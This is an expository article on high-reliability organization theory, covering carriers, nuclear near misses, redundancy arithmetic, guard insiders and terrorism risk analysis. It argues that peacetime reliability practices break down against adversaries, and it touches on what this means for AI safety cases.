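# Why peacetime reliability practices break down under active adversaries

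## What high-reliability organizations do and what their record depends on

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous, complex technology with far fewer serious accidents than its risks would suggest. The usual examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying these organizations in the mid-1980s. The working habits they described have since become advice for businesses, the crews of US Navy cruisers and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence.

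The organizations in the early studies faced problems such as rough seas, inexperienced staff and machinery that broke. While researchers were observing them, they did not face an adversary, meaning a person, group or machine that chooses its actions to make a system fail or misbehave. Whether their habits would hold up against an adversary depends on why those habits worked.

### Normal accidents, and the organizations that seldom had them

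The Berkeley work was partly an answer to the sociologist Charles Perrow. His *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, argued that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will sooner or later have an accident that nobody foresaw. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they should be expected, even if they are rare.

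The Three Mile Island accident shows the mechanism, as Scharre (2016) retells it from Perrow's account in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that the reactor needed for cooling. Emergency pumps started, but their water had to pass through a valve that someone had left closed, and a repair tag on the control panel hid the light that would have shown it was closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and its indicator light also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms.

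Each of these faults was ordinary and preventable, but in Perrow's view nobody could have listed the combinations beforehand. Extra safety devices do not solve the problem, because each adds new parts that can interact with the old ones.

The Berkeley group did not reject this. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, granted that the case for normal accidents looked well grounded in both experience and theory. Their puzzle was a handful of organizations that ran dangerous, tightly coupled systems every day and seldom had the accident. They chose three: the Navy's carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the utility Pacific Gas & Electric. (The 1987 article gives the utility's grid management as the object of study. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later history of the project, gives its Diablo Canyon nuclear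 plant.)

As Roberts acknowledges, researchers who study only organizations with good records cannot tell whether the habits they find produced those records, because failed organizations may have had the same habits. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, with Dulac and other colleagues, goes further in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), arguing that both sides of the debate misjudged their examples. Air traffic control, for instance, is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. On this reading, the good record owes at least as much to the design, and to the conditions in which people use it, as to vigilance.

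### Aboard the carriers

Of the three organizations, the carriers were the hardest to explain, because by the ordinary rules of management a carrier should be a mess. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft five miles apart and tend to stay in their jobs, while a carrier launches and lands jets on one short, moving deck with a crew that is mostly young and new. Half the officers leave each year, and the crew turns over almost completely about every forty months.

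Rochlin and colleagues thought the turnover helped. Because new people arrive constantly, even mid-deployment, the ship never stops training. Everyone but the most junior is teaching one job while learning another, and the researchers came to see the ship as one gigantic school. Chief petty officers with long service in a specialty carry knowledge from ship to ship. Newcomers question procedures that experienced crew would have stopped noticing, and the experienced crew make them argue for any change. The researchers contrast this with stable, routine civilian workplaces, where people get bored and become less vigilant.

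The article's best evidence concerns redundancy, which means having several parts, people or checks able to do the same job, so that one failure is not enough to cause an accident. A jet landing on an aircraft carrier catches a cable with its tailhook, and machinery below deck, called an arresting engine, brings it to a stop. The crew must set the engine for the speed and weight of each aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can tear out the hook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck into the sea. The ship's four arresting engines are in separate compartments, and a separate team sets each by hand. People at two other stations repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening for a mistake.

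In April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* logged its 250,000th arrested landing. With four arresting-gear engines to set for each landing, that comes to about a million settings. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced personnel put the number of serious setting errors across the whole US fleet at six or seven in twenty years, which gave an estimated rate of about one in a million. But crews did not record errors that somebody caught in time, so nobody knows how many the checks caught.

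Events on a carrier's flight deck move too fast for a chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking deck hand has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing something wrong. Nobody punishes a mistaken call, and superiors often praise a correct one in public. Leveson and colleagues note that the deck hand can only move operations towards a state that is already safe, because a carrier usually sails in fairly empty airspace and a waved-off pilot can go round again. People who copy the practice tend to miss this condition. At a busy airport, the same decision has sent aircraft close to others taking off on a crossing runway.

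The closest thing to an experiment in the article was unplanned. Before a deployment, a carrier goes through a "workup", months of practice in which the crew starts with single aircraft and builds up to crowded decks. To save money, the Navy cut one ship's workup by two weeks, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. They got through it, with the referees adapting their evaluation to compensate, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment, and officers and crew were openly unhappy with their performance. This was only one ship, and no one measured the increase in risk. Still, if two weeks made a visible difference, the safety record depends largely on the Navy's being able to decide when a crew is ready.

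According to a note in the article, the researchers followed two carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, through training and workup off California and then across the Pacific into the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of the *Theodore Roosevelt*. The article describes no attack on any of these ships, and the closest event is a drill in which the bridge took simulated casualties. One senior officer, asked what the work was like, included an enemy in the air and radar turned off to avoid detection, but he was describing the job, not something the researchers witnessed. The other two organizations were doing civilian work.

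Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime, and that the redundancy a ship needs when it expects battle damage differs in kind from the redundancy that keeps landings safe. Leveson and colleagues put more emphasis on the difference between peace and war. In peacetime, they write, the main goal of flight operations is to get aircraft off and back safely, and the ship can delay or cancel flights in bad weather with little harm. In war, the carrier operates as part of a plan set by others, in which speed may take priority over the safety of the aircraft or even of the ship. Carriers have since operated under fire, as the Truman strike group did, but the theory was developed without evidence from those operations.

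### Five habits

In 1999 Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley project early on, reviewed the case studies with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, and they condensed them into five traits that together make up what they called mindfulness. Most people who recommend HROs today have this list in mind. Several of the examples below come from Weick and Sutcliffe (2007). Their book, *Managing the Unexpected*, uses a fire to show what happens when the traits are missing. In May 2000 a planned burn of 300 acres at Cerro Grande, New Mexico, got out of control and destroyed 235 homes in Los Alamos.

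1. Preoccupation with failure. People treat any lapse or near miss as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system, and they reward those who own up. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions a sailor who won a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although the report grounded every aircraft.
2. Reluctance to simplify. People distrust a tidy diagnosis. At Cerro Grande the man in charge rated the difficulty of the burn on a three-point scale that someone had posted online by mistake. It came out as low to moderate. The correct scale would have made it moderate to high and called for more firefighters, and none of the five federal agencies involved had noticed the error.
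3. Sensitivity to operations. Some people always know what is going on right now. On the carriers, experienced crew half-listened to a constant babble over several channels and reacted almost instantly when anything departed from the routine they expected.
4. Commitment to resilience. The organization assumes that some surprises will get through and practises recovering from them. The drill with casualties on the bridge is a case: others have to pick up the work of people who are suddenly gone.
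5. Under-specification of structures, which Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed deference to expertise. In a crisis the decision moves to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. The firefighters met the opposite. At three in the morning their burn boss asked for a fresh crew of twenty, and the dispatcher told him to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven.

Much of this is good sense, but the traits are meant for catching accidental problems. The lost tool, the wrong scale and the odd word on the radio were all unintended, and anyone who looked could find them.

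### Sagan's nuclear near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the most thorough attack on the HRO position in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the theory, he sums up his opponents' view as the plausible belief that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". But in his own view, organizations pursue conflicting goals, they use technology they only partly understand, and the people involved in a decision come and go.

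Sagan tested the two views on nuclear weapons, where his opponents' view, HRO theory, should have worked best. No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, everyone involved badly wants to keep it that way, and the people who handle the weapons are disciplined and intensively trained. Sagan searched formerly classified archives, according to his publisher, Princeton University Press, and found a history of close calls. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, a bear at a base fence set off an alarm meant to detect saboteurs, and the false alarm nearly sent nuclear-armed aircraft into the air.

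Several objections follow from the cases. Backup systems and extra alarms make an organization more complicated and can themselves cause incidents. The bear, for example, would not have caused one without the sabotage alarm. Organizations also learn less from near misses than the theory requires. According to Robertson's (2022) review of *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan used later events, such as the nuclear alert of 1973, to check whether the military had learned from earlier ones, and found that in some cases it had not. When incidents ended safely, it was often because of one person's common sense rather than the design of the system.

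Leveson and colleagues think Sagan's cases do not settle the matter, and they have a point. One can read the same stories as proof that we were lucky or that the defences held well, and no number of near misses would decide between the two theories. But Sagan's cases are more useful here than the carrier studies in one respect, because they come from an organization that had an enemy. Its people had to guard against attack and accident at the same time, and measures against one could make the other more likely.

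### Systems that exist because of an enemy

Scharre states the difference most directly in a study of weapons that would pick and attack targets on their own. He writes that everyone who works on a spacecraft or at a nuclear power plant is trying to make it operate safely, and no enemy is trying to sabotage it. A military system, by contrast, exists because there is an enemy. The distinction is a little too neat, since nuclear sites do employ guards (Sagan wrote a paper on the problems they can cause), but it accurately describes what the HRO researchers saw.

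Scharre argues that competition adds six ways for things to go wrong, on top of the normal accidents that complex systems have anyway: incomplete information, a faster pace of interactions, unanticipated interactions between the opposing systems, hacking, spoofing, and "behavioral hacking". Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as real, and behavioral hacking means exploiting a system's predictable behavior. Jamming, which is not on his list, means drowning out a radio signal so that the receiver loses it.

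His two main examples show that an opponent can do damage without any clever tricks. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right; the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The fault was natural, of the kind Perrow wrote about, but the rivalry took away the usual ways of dealing with it. An engineer at a power station who gets a strange reading can call the manufacturer. The Soviets had a hotline to Washington, but an American denial would have been worthless because the Americans would deny a real attack too. The Soviets also had only minutes to decide.

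The second example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes. American regulators first blamed one large automated sale and how fast trading programs reacted to it. Five years later the Justice Department indicted a London trader for manipulating the market with his own algorithms, which would make the crash partly a case of behavioral hacking. The causes remain in dispute. Scharre focuses on how regulators responded. They introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. He points out that no regulator can halt a war this way.

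HRO habits may well be necessary in war, and Scharre does not think military organizations should abandon them. He counts the Patriot shootdowns of two friendly aircraft in 2003 as normal accidents, and his later book, *Army of None* (2018), describes how the Navy adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner. In the book, he suggests that autonomous weapons are safe only in the hands of high-reliability organizations. But the peacetime studies cannot show that these habits are enough in war.

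### The same advice for AI developers

The argument has moved from weapons to AI in general. In a short note, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) uses the five traits to argue that people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organization wherever mistakes could be catastrophic. The AI should watch for anomalies and near misses, combine diverse models so that one model's error does not decide the outcome, and monitor the human team for overconfidence. Dietterich would not deploy the technology where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. Later writers have extended this advice to companies whose models may be dangerous even to run.

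One of Dietterich's examples is relevant to adversaries, although he does not use it that way. Police in South Wales tried face recognition at 15 public events. It correctly picked out 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. He suggests that an organization can tolerate this if staff check every alarm and study the pattern of errors. The same software would be no less accurate in a body camera, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not tolerate those errors, because there would be no time to check the alarm.

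Dietterich sets out to control errors by users and errors in software. He does not discuss attackers, except perhaps where he lists "frequent adversarial reviews" among HRO habits. Those reviews resemble the work of a red team, a group of people or programs hired or assigned to attack a system to test it. The omission matters more once a developer has to justify releasing a system, for example with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case that is sound for an environment without attackers may be worth very little in one that has them.

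### Six conditions

The following list of conditions the HRO record depended on is this reference's own synthesis of the works above. None of those works presents the list in this form, although Leveson and colleagues come close to the first and last items, and Scharre's six additions are roughly ways of breaking the others.

1. Chance failures. On a carrier, things break or people slip without regard to what else has gone wrong that day. Redundancy leans on this. Leveson and colleagues note that the successful HRO examples of redundancy all guard against random failures of single components. The estimate of one bad setting in a million also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which it need not do if somebody is choosing the moment.
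2. Independent checks. A second safeguard helps only if whatever defeats the first leaves it standing. Cross-checking leans on this, as in the four arresting engines with their separate compartments and crews. The space shuttle *Challenger* shows how it goes wrong even without an enemy: the failure of the main seal in a booster joint led to the failure of its backup, and managers had approved a cold-weather launch partly because they trusted the backup.
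3. Honest signals. At Three Mile Island the instruments misled the operators, but nobody was trying to mislead them. Sensitivity to operations leans on this condition. People who listen for departures from routine will catch a slip, and they may hear nothing odd in a false message that someone has written to sound routine.
4. A hazard that does not learn. Wind and salt water do not study the manual. Learning from near misses leans on this, and so do standard procedures, which Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's book of historical errors. Each entry closes off one way of failing, and it stays closed as long as the hazard does not go looking for another. Against an opponent, a well-drilled routine is also something to predict and exploit.
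5. A shared purpose. Everyone on the flight deck wants the aircraft back in one piece. The deck hand's right to stop operations leans on this, as does the rule that nobody suffers for reporting an error or raising a false alarm. Give the same right to someone who wants the ship out of action, and he can halt flying whenever he likes and expect no punishment for it.
6. Control of one's own tempo. The ship can wave off a landing, cancel a day's flying or wait until the crew is ready. Continual training leans on this, and the shortened workup gives some idea of how little it takes to disturb it. In that case the cause was a budget. Petrov, with minutes to decide, had lost this condition almost entirely.

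These conditions can fail separately, so it makes little sense to ask whether HRO practices work against adversaries in general. Jamming a ship's radio disrupts its signals but doesn't change the crew's loyalty to one another. A disloyal technician breaks that loyalty but may leave every instrument accurate. Some practices depend on more than one condition. Having a second person check a dangerous step helps only if that person has an independent view of the facts and wants the same outcome, so an adversary can defeat the check by undermining either one.

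## How the arithmetic of failure changes when an opponent chooses it

Reliability engineers multiply small probabilities to get tiny ones. Two of the six conditions justify this: failures happen by chance, and the checks against them are independent. An opponent can invalidate the multiplication in several ways, and a few invented numbers show how large the error can be.

### Four small calculations

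Suppose a system meets a thousand different scenarios equally often and always fails in exactly one of them. In ordinary use, it fails 0.1 percent of the time. An attacker who knows the bad scenario and can bring it about can make the system fail every time. The system is the same in both cases, but the 0.1 percent rate assumed that the bad scenario would come up only once in a thousand uses.

An attacker who does not know the bad scenario can search for it. If he can try the scenarios one by one and rule out those that don't work, he needs about 500 tries on average and at most 1,000. Once he finds it, he can use it again until somebody repairs the flaw. This assumes that he can stage the scenario. If the system fails only in a once-a-decade storm, knowing this is of little use to him unless he is willing to wait for one.

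Suppose three checks each miss 1 percent of the faults that reach them. If the checks are independent, all three miss the same fault with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose 5 percent of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats all three at once, such as a shared power supply or a mistake in the manual that all three inspectors learned from. That cause alone lets through 5 percent of 1 percent of faults, or 1 in 2,000. The other misses, if they are independent, add less than one in a million. The combined miss rate is therefore about 500 times the rate for fully independent checks, even though 95 percent of each check's misses have nothing to do with the other checks.

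This is common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, puts common causes at typically a tenth of all failures, twice the share assumed here. Redundancy cannot push the total failure rate below the rate of common-cause failures. In the example, a second check improves the rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,700, a third improves it only to 1 in 2,000, and a fourth would achieve almost nothing. Jones recommends using parts from different manufacturers, built on different technologies, with no shared power, control or location. That advice also holds against an opponent, but the 5 percent figure does not, because it is an average over random faults, and an attacker who finds the shared cause can use it every time.

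The third calculation concerns persistence. Suppose that each attempt on a system has a 0.1 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that 5,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 percent, so the attacker has about a 99.3 percent chance of getting in at least once. His chance of having succeeded passes 50 percent on the 693rd attempt. The attack success rate for the same system is therefore 0.1 percent per attempt but 99.3 percent per target attacked 5,000 times, and a reader who sees only the first figure may think the system is much safer than it is.

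The result assumes that the attacker can keep trying with little effort and that nobody stops him. If the system locks him out for good after 100 attempts, his chance of getting in is only 9.5 percent. The result also assumes that each try has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success. If instead one system in a thousand has a flaw that lets the attacker in on the first try, and the rest have none, the chance per system is still 0.1 percent, but 5,000 tries on one system are no more likely to succeed than a single try.

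To get past the three independent checks, an intruder might need a forged badge, a door code and a cover story. Say each new attempt at any one of these has a 1 percent chance of passing its check. If the intruder learns only whether the whole attempt worked, he has to get all three right at once, which takes a million tries on average. If he learns which check stopped him, he can try badges until one passes, keep that badge, and move on to the code and then the story. Each takes about 100 tries, so he needs about 300 in all. With six checks, he would need about a trillion tries if he learned only the overall result, and about 600 if he learned which check stopped him.

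An attacker can guess a code one part at a time only if they get feedback on each part and the parts they have solved stay solved. Changing the code after every failure prevents them from keeping solved parts. Many login pages limit feedback by not showing whether the user name or the password was wrong. This annoys honest users, who would make fewer mistakes with a clearer message. On an aircraft carrier, where people call out a wrong setting so that somebody can fix it, such secrecy would be dangerous.

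### More guards and less security

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the United States hurried more guards to its nuclear sites, and experts urged Congress to add still more. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards might make the sites less secure. He treated extra guards as a kind of redundancy and described three ways redundancy backfires.

One is common-cause failure, which he explains with jet engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. In a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints, Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures destroy the other engines. Suppose each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing on a flight. The chance of losing all power is 1 percent with one engine, about 0.8 percent with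 two, and about 1.2 percent with three. According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it chose two engines for the 777.

In a guard force, the equivalent of the exploding engine is an insider who works for the attackers. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of being an insider (again an invented figure), a force of five has a 4.9 percent chance of including at least one, and a force of twenty has an 18 percent chance.

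Sagan's next mechanism is shirking. Guards, unlike engines, know about one another, and people tend to try less hard when they believe somebody else will cover for them. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Switches on the spacecraft had apparently been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. This is a guess, since nobody knows how ten reviewers would have done.

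The remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because of the added safety, as the *Challenger* managers did when they counted on the backup seal. Sagan also cites research on laws requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles, after which poisonings increased because parents left the bottles lying about. Norman adds the danger of dedicated workers, who will prop open a locked door with a waste basket or write down a password that is too hard to remember so they can finish a job. These workers fully share the organization's purpose, but the door they prop open also lets an intruder in.

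In Sagan's numerical model of shirking, a guard working alone is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero at six guards. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, kept the 75 percent starting point but changed how effectiveness falls. In one version, each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, and in another by 0.95. In a further version, a lone guard is only 10 percent effective, and each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 until the force has about ten members, after which effectiveness slowly declines.

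The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force, in percent, calculated as 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*, where *n* is the number of guards and *e* is the effectiveness of each. Bunn does not print the formula, but it reproduces his figures.

| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each | Rising, then falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 10 |
| 2 | 84 | 87 | 92 | 23 |
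| 3 | 83 | 90 | 97 | 37 |
| 5 | 56 | 92 | 99 | 69 |
| 6 | 0 | 91 | 99 | 82 |
| 10 | 0 | 85 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 15 | 0 | 70 | over 99 | over 99 |

Sagan assumes that effectiveness falls by 15 percentage points with each added guard, so a site should stop at two. If it falls by 15 percent instead, the site should stop at about five, and adding too many does much less harm. With a fall of 5 percent, there is hardly any reason to worry about adding too many. Bunn finds a percentage decline more plausible because many sites have large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not believe that six guards are useless. This argument is weaker than it looks, since Sagan's complaint was that managers add guards because doing so is tempting. But Bunn does not claim to know the right curve: "From first principles alone, we have no basis for judging the answers."

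He draws a rising curve because a larger force might stand and fight. Guards at some American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack, because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned and saw no point in dying. He also adds to Sagan's side of the argument. A site that expands its force quickly may overwork its existing guards, rush background checks on new ones and hold down pay. The interviews suggested that all of this was happening after 2001.

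The two disagree more directly about insiders. Bunn argues that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be a disaster, while one among twenty would make little difference. He adds that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody does anything critical alone. With the invented 1 percent from above, a force of twenty has a 1.7 percent chance of containing at least two insiders, compared with 18 percent for at least one. The rule therefore helps a great deal if insiders turn up independently, but less if one of them recommends a friend for the next vacancy. Bunn's comparison of five with twenty works for a traitor who joins in a gunfight, but nineteen loyal colleagues may not be able to make up for a traitor who switches off an alarm or hands over the patrol schedule.

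Part of the trouble is that "redundancy" covers different things. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, separate true redundancy, where several identical units do the same job and only the best result counts (several radio links carrying one message), from expanded capacity, where every unit's output is useful (additional armored divisions). Guards can be either. Two guards watching the same screen are redundant, and if each relies on the other, the second may add nothing. In a gunfight, the second adds firepower. Sagan's argument is strongest for watching and Bunn's for fighting. The formula behind the table fits only watching, since it counts the force as successful if any one guard succeeds. It also treats the guards as independent for any given *e*, which leaves out the insider.

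Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's mechanisms with managers who keep hiring guards until they feel secure. Only the common-cause mechanism (insiders) reduced security on its own. Shirking wasted money and worsened the insider problem, because managers hired more guards to make up for the lost effort. Overcompensation did not reduce security on its own either, but it led managers to take on more risky facilities until the site was vulnerable again.

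The result on shirking depends a good deal on an assumption about how guards' effectiveness falls as the force grows. In the conference version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan assumes that a guard's effectiveness drops to 70 percent when the force is a fifth larger than it needs to be, and levels off at 55 percent once the force has doubled. Since effectiveness never approaches zero, enough hiring eventually makes up for the shirking. But a force a fifth above normal has only 84 percent of the normal force's strength, so a manager who added a few guards and stopped there would have made security worse. Probably the most useful finding is that security recovered when the capacity to vet and supervise guards grew along with the force.

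None of this comes from data on real guards. At a Stanford panel in 2017, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn made them both realize how little good empirical work on insiders existed, which led to a joint book (panel transcript, CISAC, *Insider Threats*, 2017). Bunn had proposed in 2004 to get some of the missing numbers from mock attacks. He also objected to discussing a guard force's effectiveness without specifying the attackers, since guards who can beat three attackers may be helpless against ten. Regulators address this by defining a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a facility must be able to defeat.

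### Putting a probability on an attack

How likely an attack is remains a separate question, and after 2001 the US Department of Homeland Security tried to answer it with probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers had developed the method for reactor accidents. They list the ways in which a plant can fail, estimate how likely each one is, and weigh it by the harm it would do. For terrorism this became a product of three factors:

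Risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds if it occurs × consequences if it succeeds.

Tony Cox, a risk analyst, had already criticized the formula, partly for ignoring how the three factors depend on one another. Defenders of the department's practice replied that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, and that terrorists are no different from earthquakes in this respect. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can learn about the analysis and respond to it.

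In their example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and chooses the third, avoiding the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably would not work. Whatever order the experts produce, the two attacks they rank as most likely now have probability zero. A different attacker, unsure of his own judgment, might pick whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. The experts' prediction would then always be right, even if they had generated it at random.

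Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can also do research. In Brown and Cox's main example, he must choose between plan A, which both sides think has a 30 percent chance of working, and plan B, which they give 60 percent. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at whichever is attacked. The attacker cares only about success, so a conventional analyst predicts plan B and spends the whole budget protecting its target.

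Suppose, however, that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 0.6 probability that it would, in which case he carries it out. Otherwise he tries A, at a target the defender has left undefended. The table shows the expected deaths in this case and two others. In the last column, he can test both plans, prefers A if both would work, and does not attack if neither would. Brown and Cox calculate the middle column, and the other columns follow from their figures.

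| Defense | Attacker can test nothing | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The conventional choice is best if the attacker can learn nothing, or too little to change his mind. In a variant that Brown and Cox describe, the attacker's research can only move his estimate to 40 or 80 percent for B and to 25 or 35 percent for A, so he still picks B every time. In the other two columns, protecting both targets lightly is better. The experts' estimates of 30 percent for A and 60 percent for B are correct throughout, but the experts wrongly assume that the attacker will act on the same information they have now.

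By Brown and Cox's numbers, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 percent when the attacker can research both plans, since he no longer wastes an attempt on a plan that was going to fail. This hardly supports their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest in this case because the attacker will sometimes find that neither plan is worth trying. The chance of an attempt does fall, from certainty to 72 percent, but the defender gains little because the attacker gives up only attempts that would have failed.

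Past data can mislead in a similar way. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, type A attacks have succeeded 505 times out of 1,100 (46 percent) and type B attacks 110 times out of 1,011 (11 percent), so a defender would strengthen the target of type A. But the attackers know that some of them are elite and some are ordinary. Elite attackers succeeded in 50 percent of A attacks and 91 percent of B attacks, and ordinary ones in 5 and 10 percent. B is about twice as easy for both groups, but the totals hide this because the elite nearly always attacked A. If better defenses at A push them towards B, more attacks will succeed. The example is a little contrived, because Brown and Cox do not explain why the elite would choose the harder attack 1,000 times out of 1,011, and the 91 percent is based on only eleven cases. Still, a defender who sees only the totals cannot notice the problem. In a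 rejoinder to their critics, Brown and Cox add that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be worse than useless when the terrorists know things the analysts do not.

The standard method is more defensible than this criticism may suggest. A probability can express ignorance about a person's plans as well as about the weather, and Brown and Cox use such probabilities themselves. They also accept that an analyst could use a decision tree or a game tree to model what the attacker might learn. So they object to analysts who write down one number for the attacker's choice and stop there. A government also needs at least a rough idea of how often attacks happen to decide how much to spend on terrorism and how much on floods.

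### Planning for the worst case

Brown and Cox advise the defender to choose the option with the least bad worst result. Let *L*(*d*, *a*) be the loss when the defender picks defense *d* and the attacker picks attack *a*. Standard analysis assigns a probability *p*(*a*) to each attack and chooses the *d* that minimizes the sum of *p*(*a*) × *L*(*d*, *a*). The minimax rule ignores these probabilities and chooses the *d* for which the largest *L*(*d*, *a*) is smallest. Brown and Cox use a milder version, which considers the range of probabilities the defender cannot rule out and minimizes the worst expected loss within that range. In the last table, the defender would protect both targets lightly, because the worst figure in that row is 144,000, compared with 342,000 and 612,000 in the others.

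When the defender can divide a budget more finely, the minimax rule tends to make the attacker's best options equally good. Suppose attacks on three sites would kill 100, 60 and 10 people, and the defender has six guards, each of whom prevents 10 deaths at his site. A planner who is sure the attacker wants the biggest target sends all six guards there, which cuts the loss at that site to 40. An attacker who can see this goes to the second site and kills 60. The minimax plan puts five guards at the first site and one at the second, so an attack on either would kill 50. The third site needs no guards as long as the attacker can do more damage elsewhere.

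*Choosing What to Protect* (2007), by Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, uses game theory to study a harder version of the problem, in which the defender does not know how much the attacker values each target and the attacker can see the defenses. Strengthening one site makes an attack on the others more likely, and sometimes the defender does best to leave a site unprotected. The defender also prefers to make the allocation of defenses public. Publicity ruined the forecast in the story of the five ranked attacks because that plan depended on guessing what the attacker would do, without allowing for his reading it. When the defender has allowed for that, visible defenses can steer the attacker towards targets that matter less.

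This kind of caution has drawbacks. If the attacker in Brown and Cox's example really can learn nothing, protecting both targets leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting B. Someone who always prepares for the worst will also spend heavily on attackers who may not exist, and the rule doesn't determine how large the whole budget should be. Defenders still need judgment, because the rule covers only the attacks somebody has listed and misses any that nobody thought of.

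### Measuring effort instead of time

Computer scientists had run into the same difficulty earlier, when they tried to measure security as engineers measure reliability. An engineer can say that a device runs for 10,000 hours on average before it fails. The corresponding statement about break-ins makes little sense, since a system that nobody attacks can run for ever without one. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed to replace the hours with the attacker's effort. They define a security function

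*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*),

where *E* is the effort that the next breach will take. *R*(*e*) is then the probability that the system survives an attack on which somebody spends effort *e*. Cryptographers already thought roughly like this when they compared the cost of breaking a cipher with the value of the data behind it.

Effort can include money, skill and working time, and it covers attacks that hours of operation cannot. An attacker may practice on someone else's copy of the system, or offer a bribe, which takes no time but works better the larger it is. Littlewood and colleagues want to keep resistance to a given effort separate from how much effort attackers will make in a year. Resistance is closer to a property of the system, while yearly effort depends on the surroundings, so a bank and a school could run the same software and suffer very different numbers of break-ins.

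In the simplest reliability models, the chance of failure in the next hour does not depend on how many hours have passed. The 5,000 tries above follow this pattern, with one try as the unit of effort and *R*(*e*) = 0.999^*e*. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that real attacks follow it. An attacker who tries his best ideas first becomes less likely to succeed with each later try, but he also learns from his failures, which makes success more likely. The two effects might roughly cancel out, which would make the simple model usable, but the researchers had no data to check whether they do.

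The intruder with the badge, the code and the cover story shows how much learning can help an attacker. If he knows which check stopped him each time, he has about an 8 percent chance of getting in within the first hundred tries. If those fail, his chance rises to about 26 percent in the next hundred, and if those fail too, to about 38 percent in the hundred after that. The owner sees only failed attempts and may take two hundred of them as evidence that the defenses are sound, even though the intruder may already have a working badge and code.

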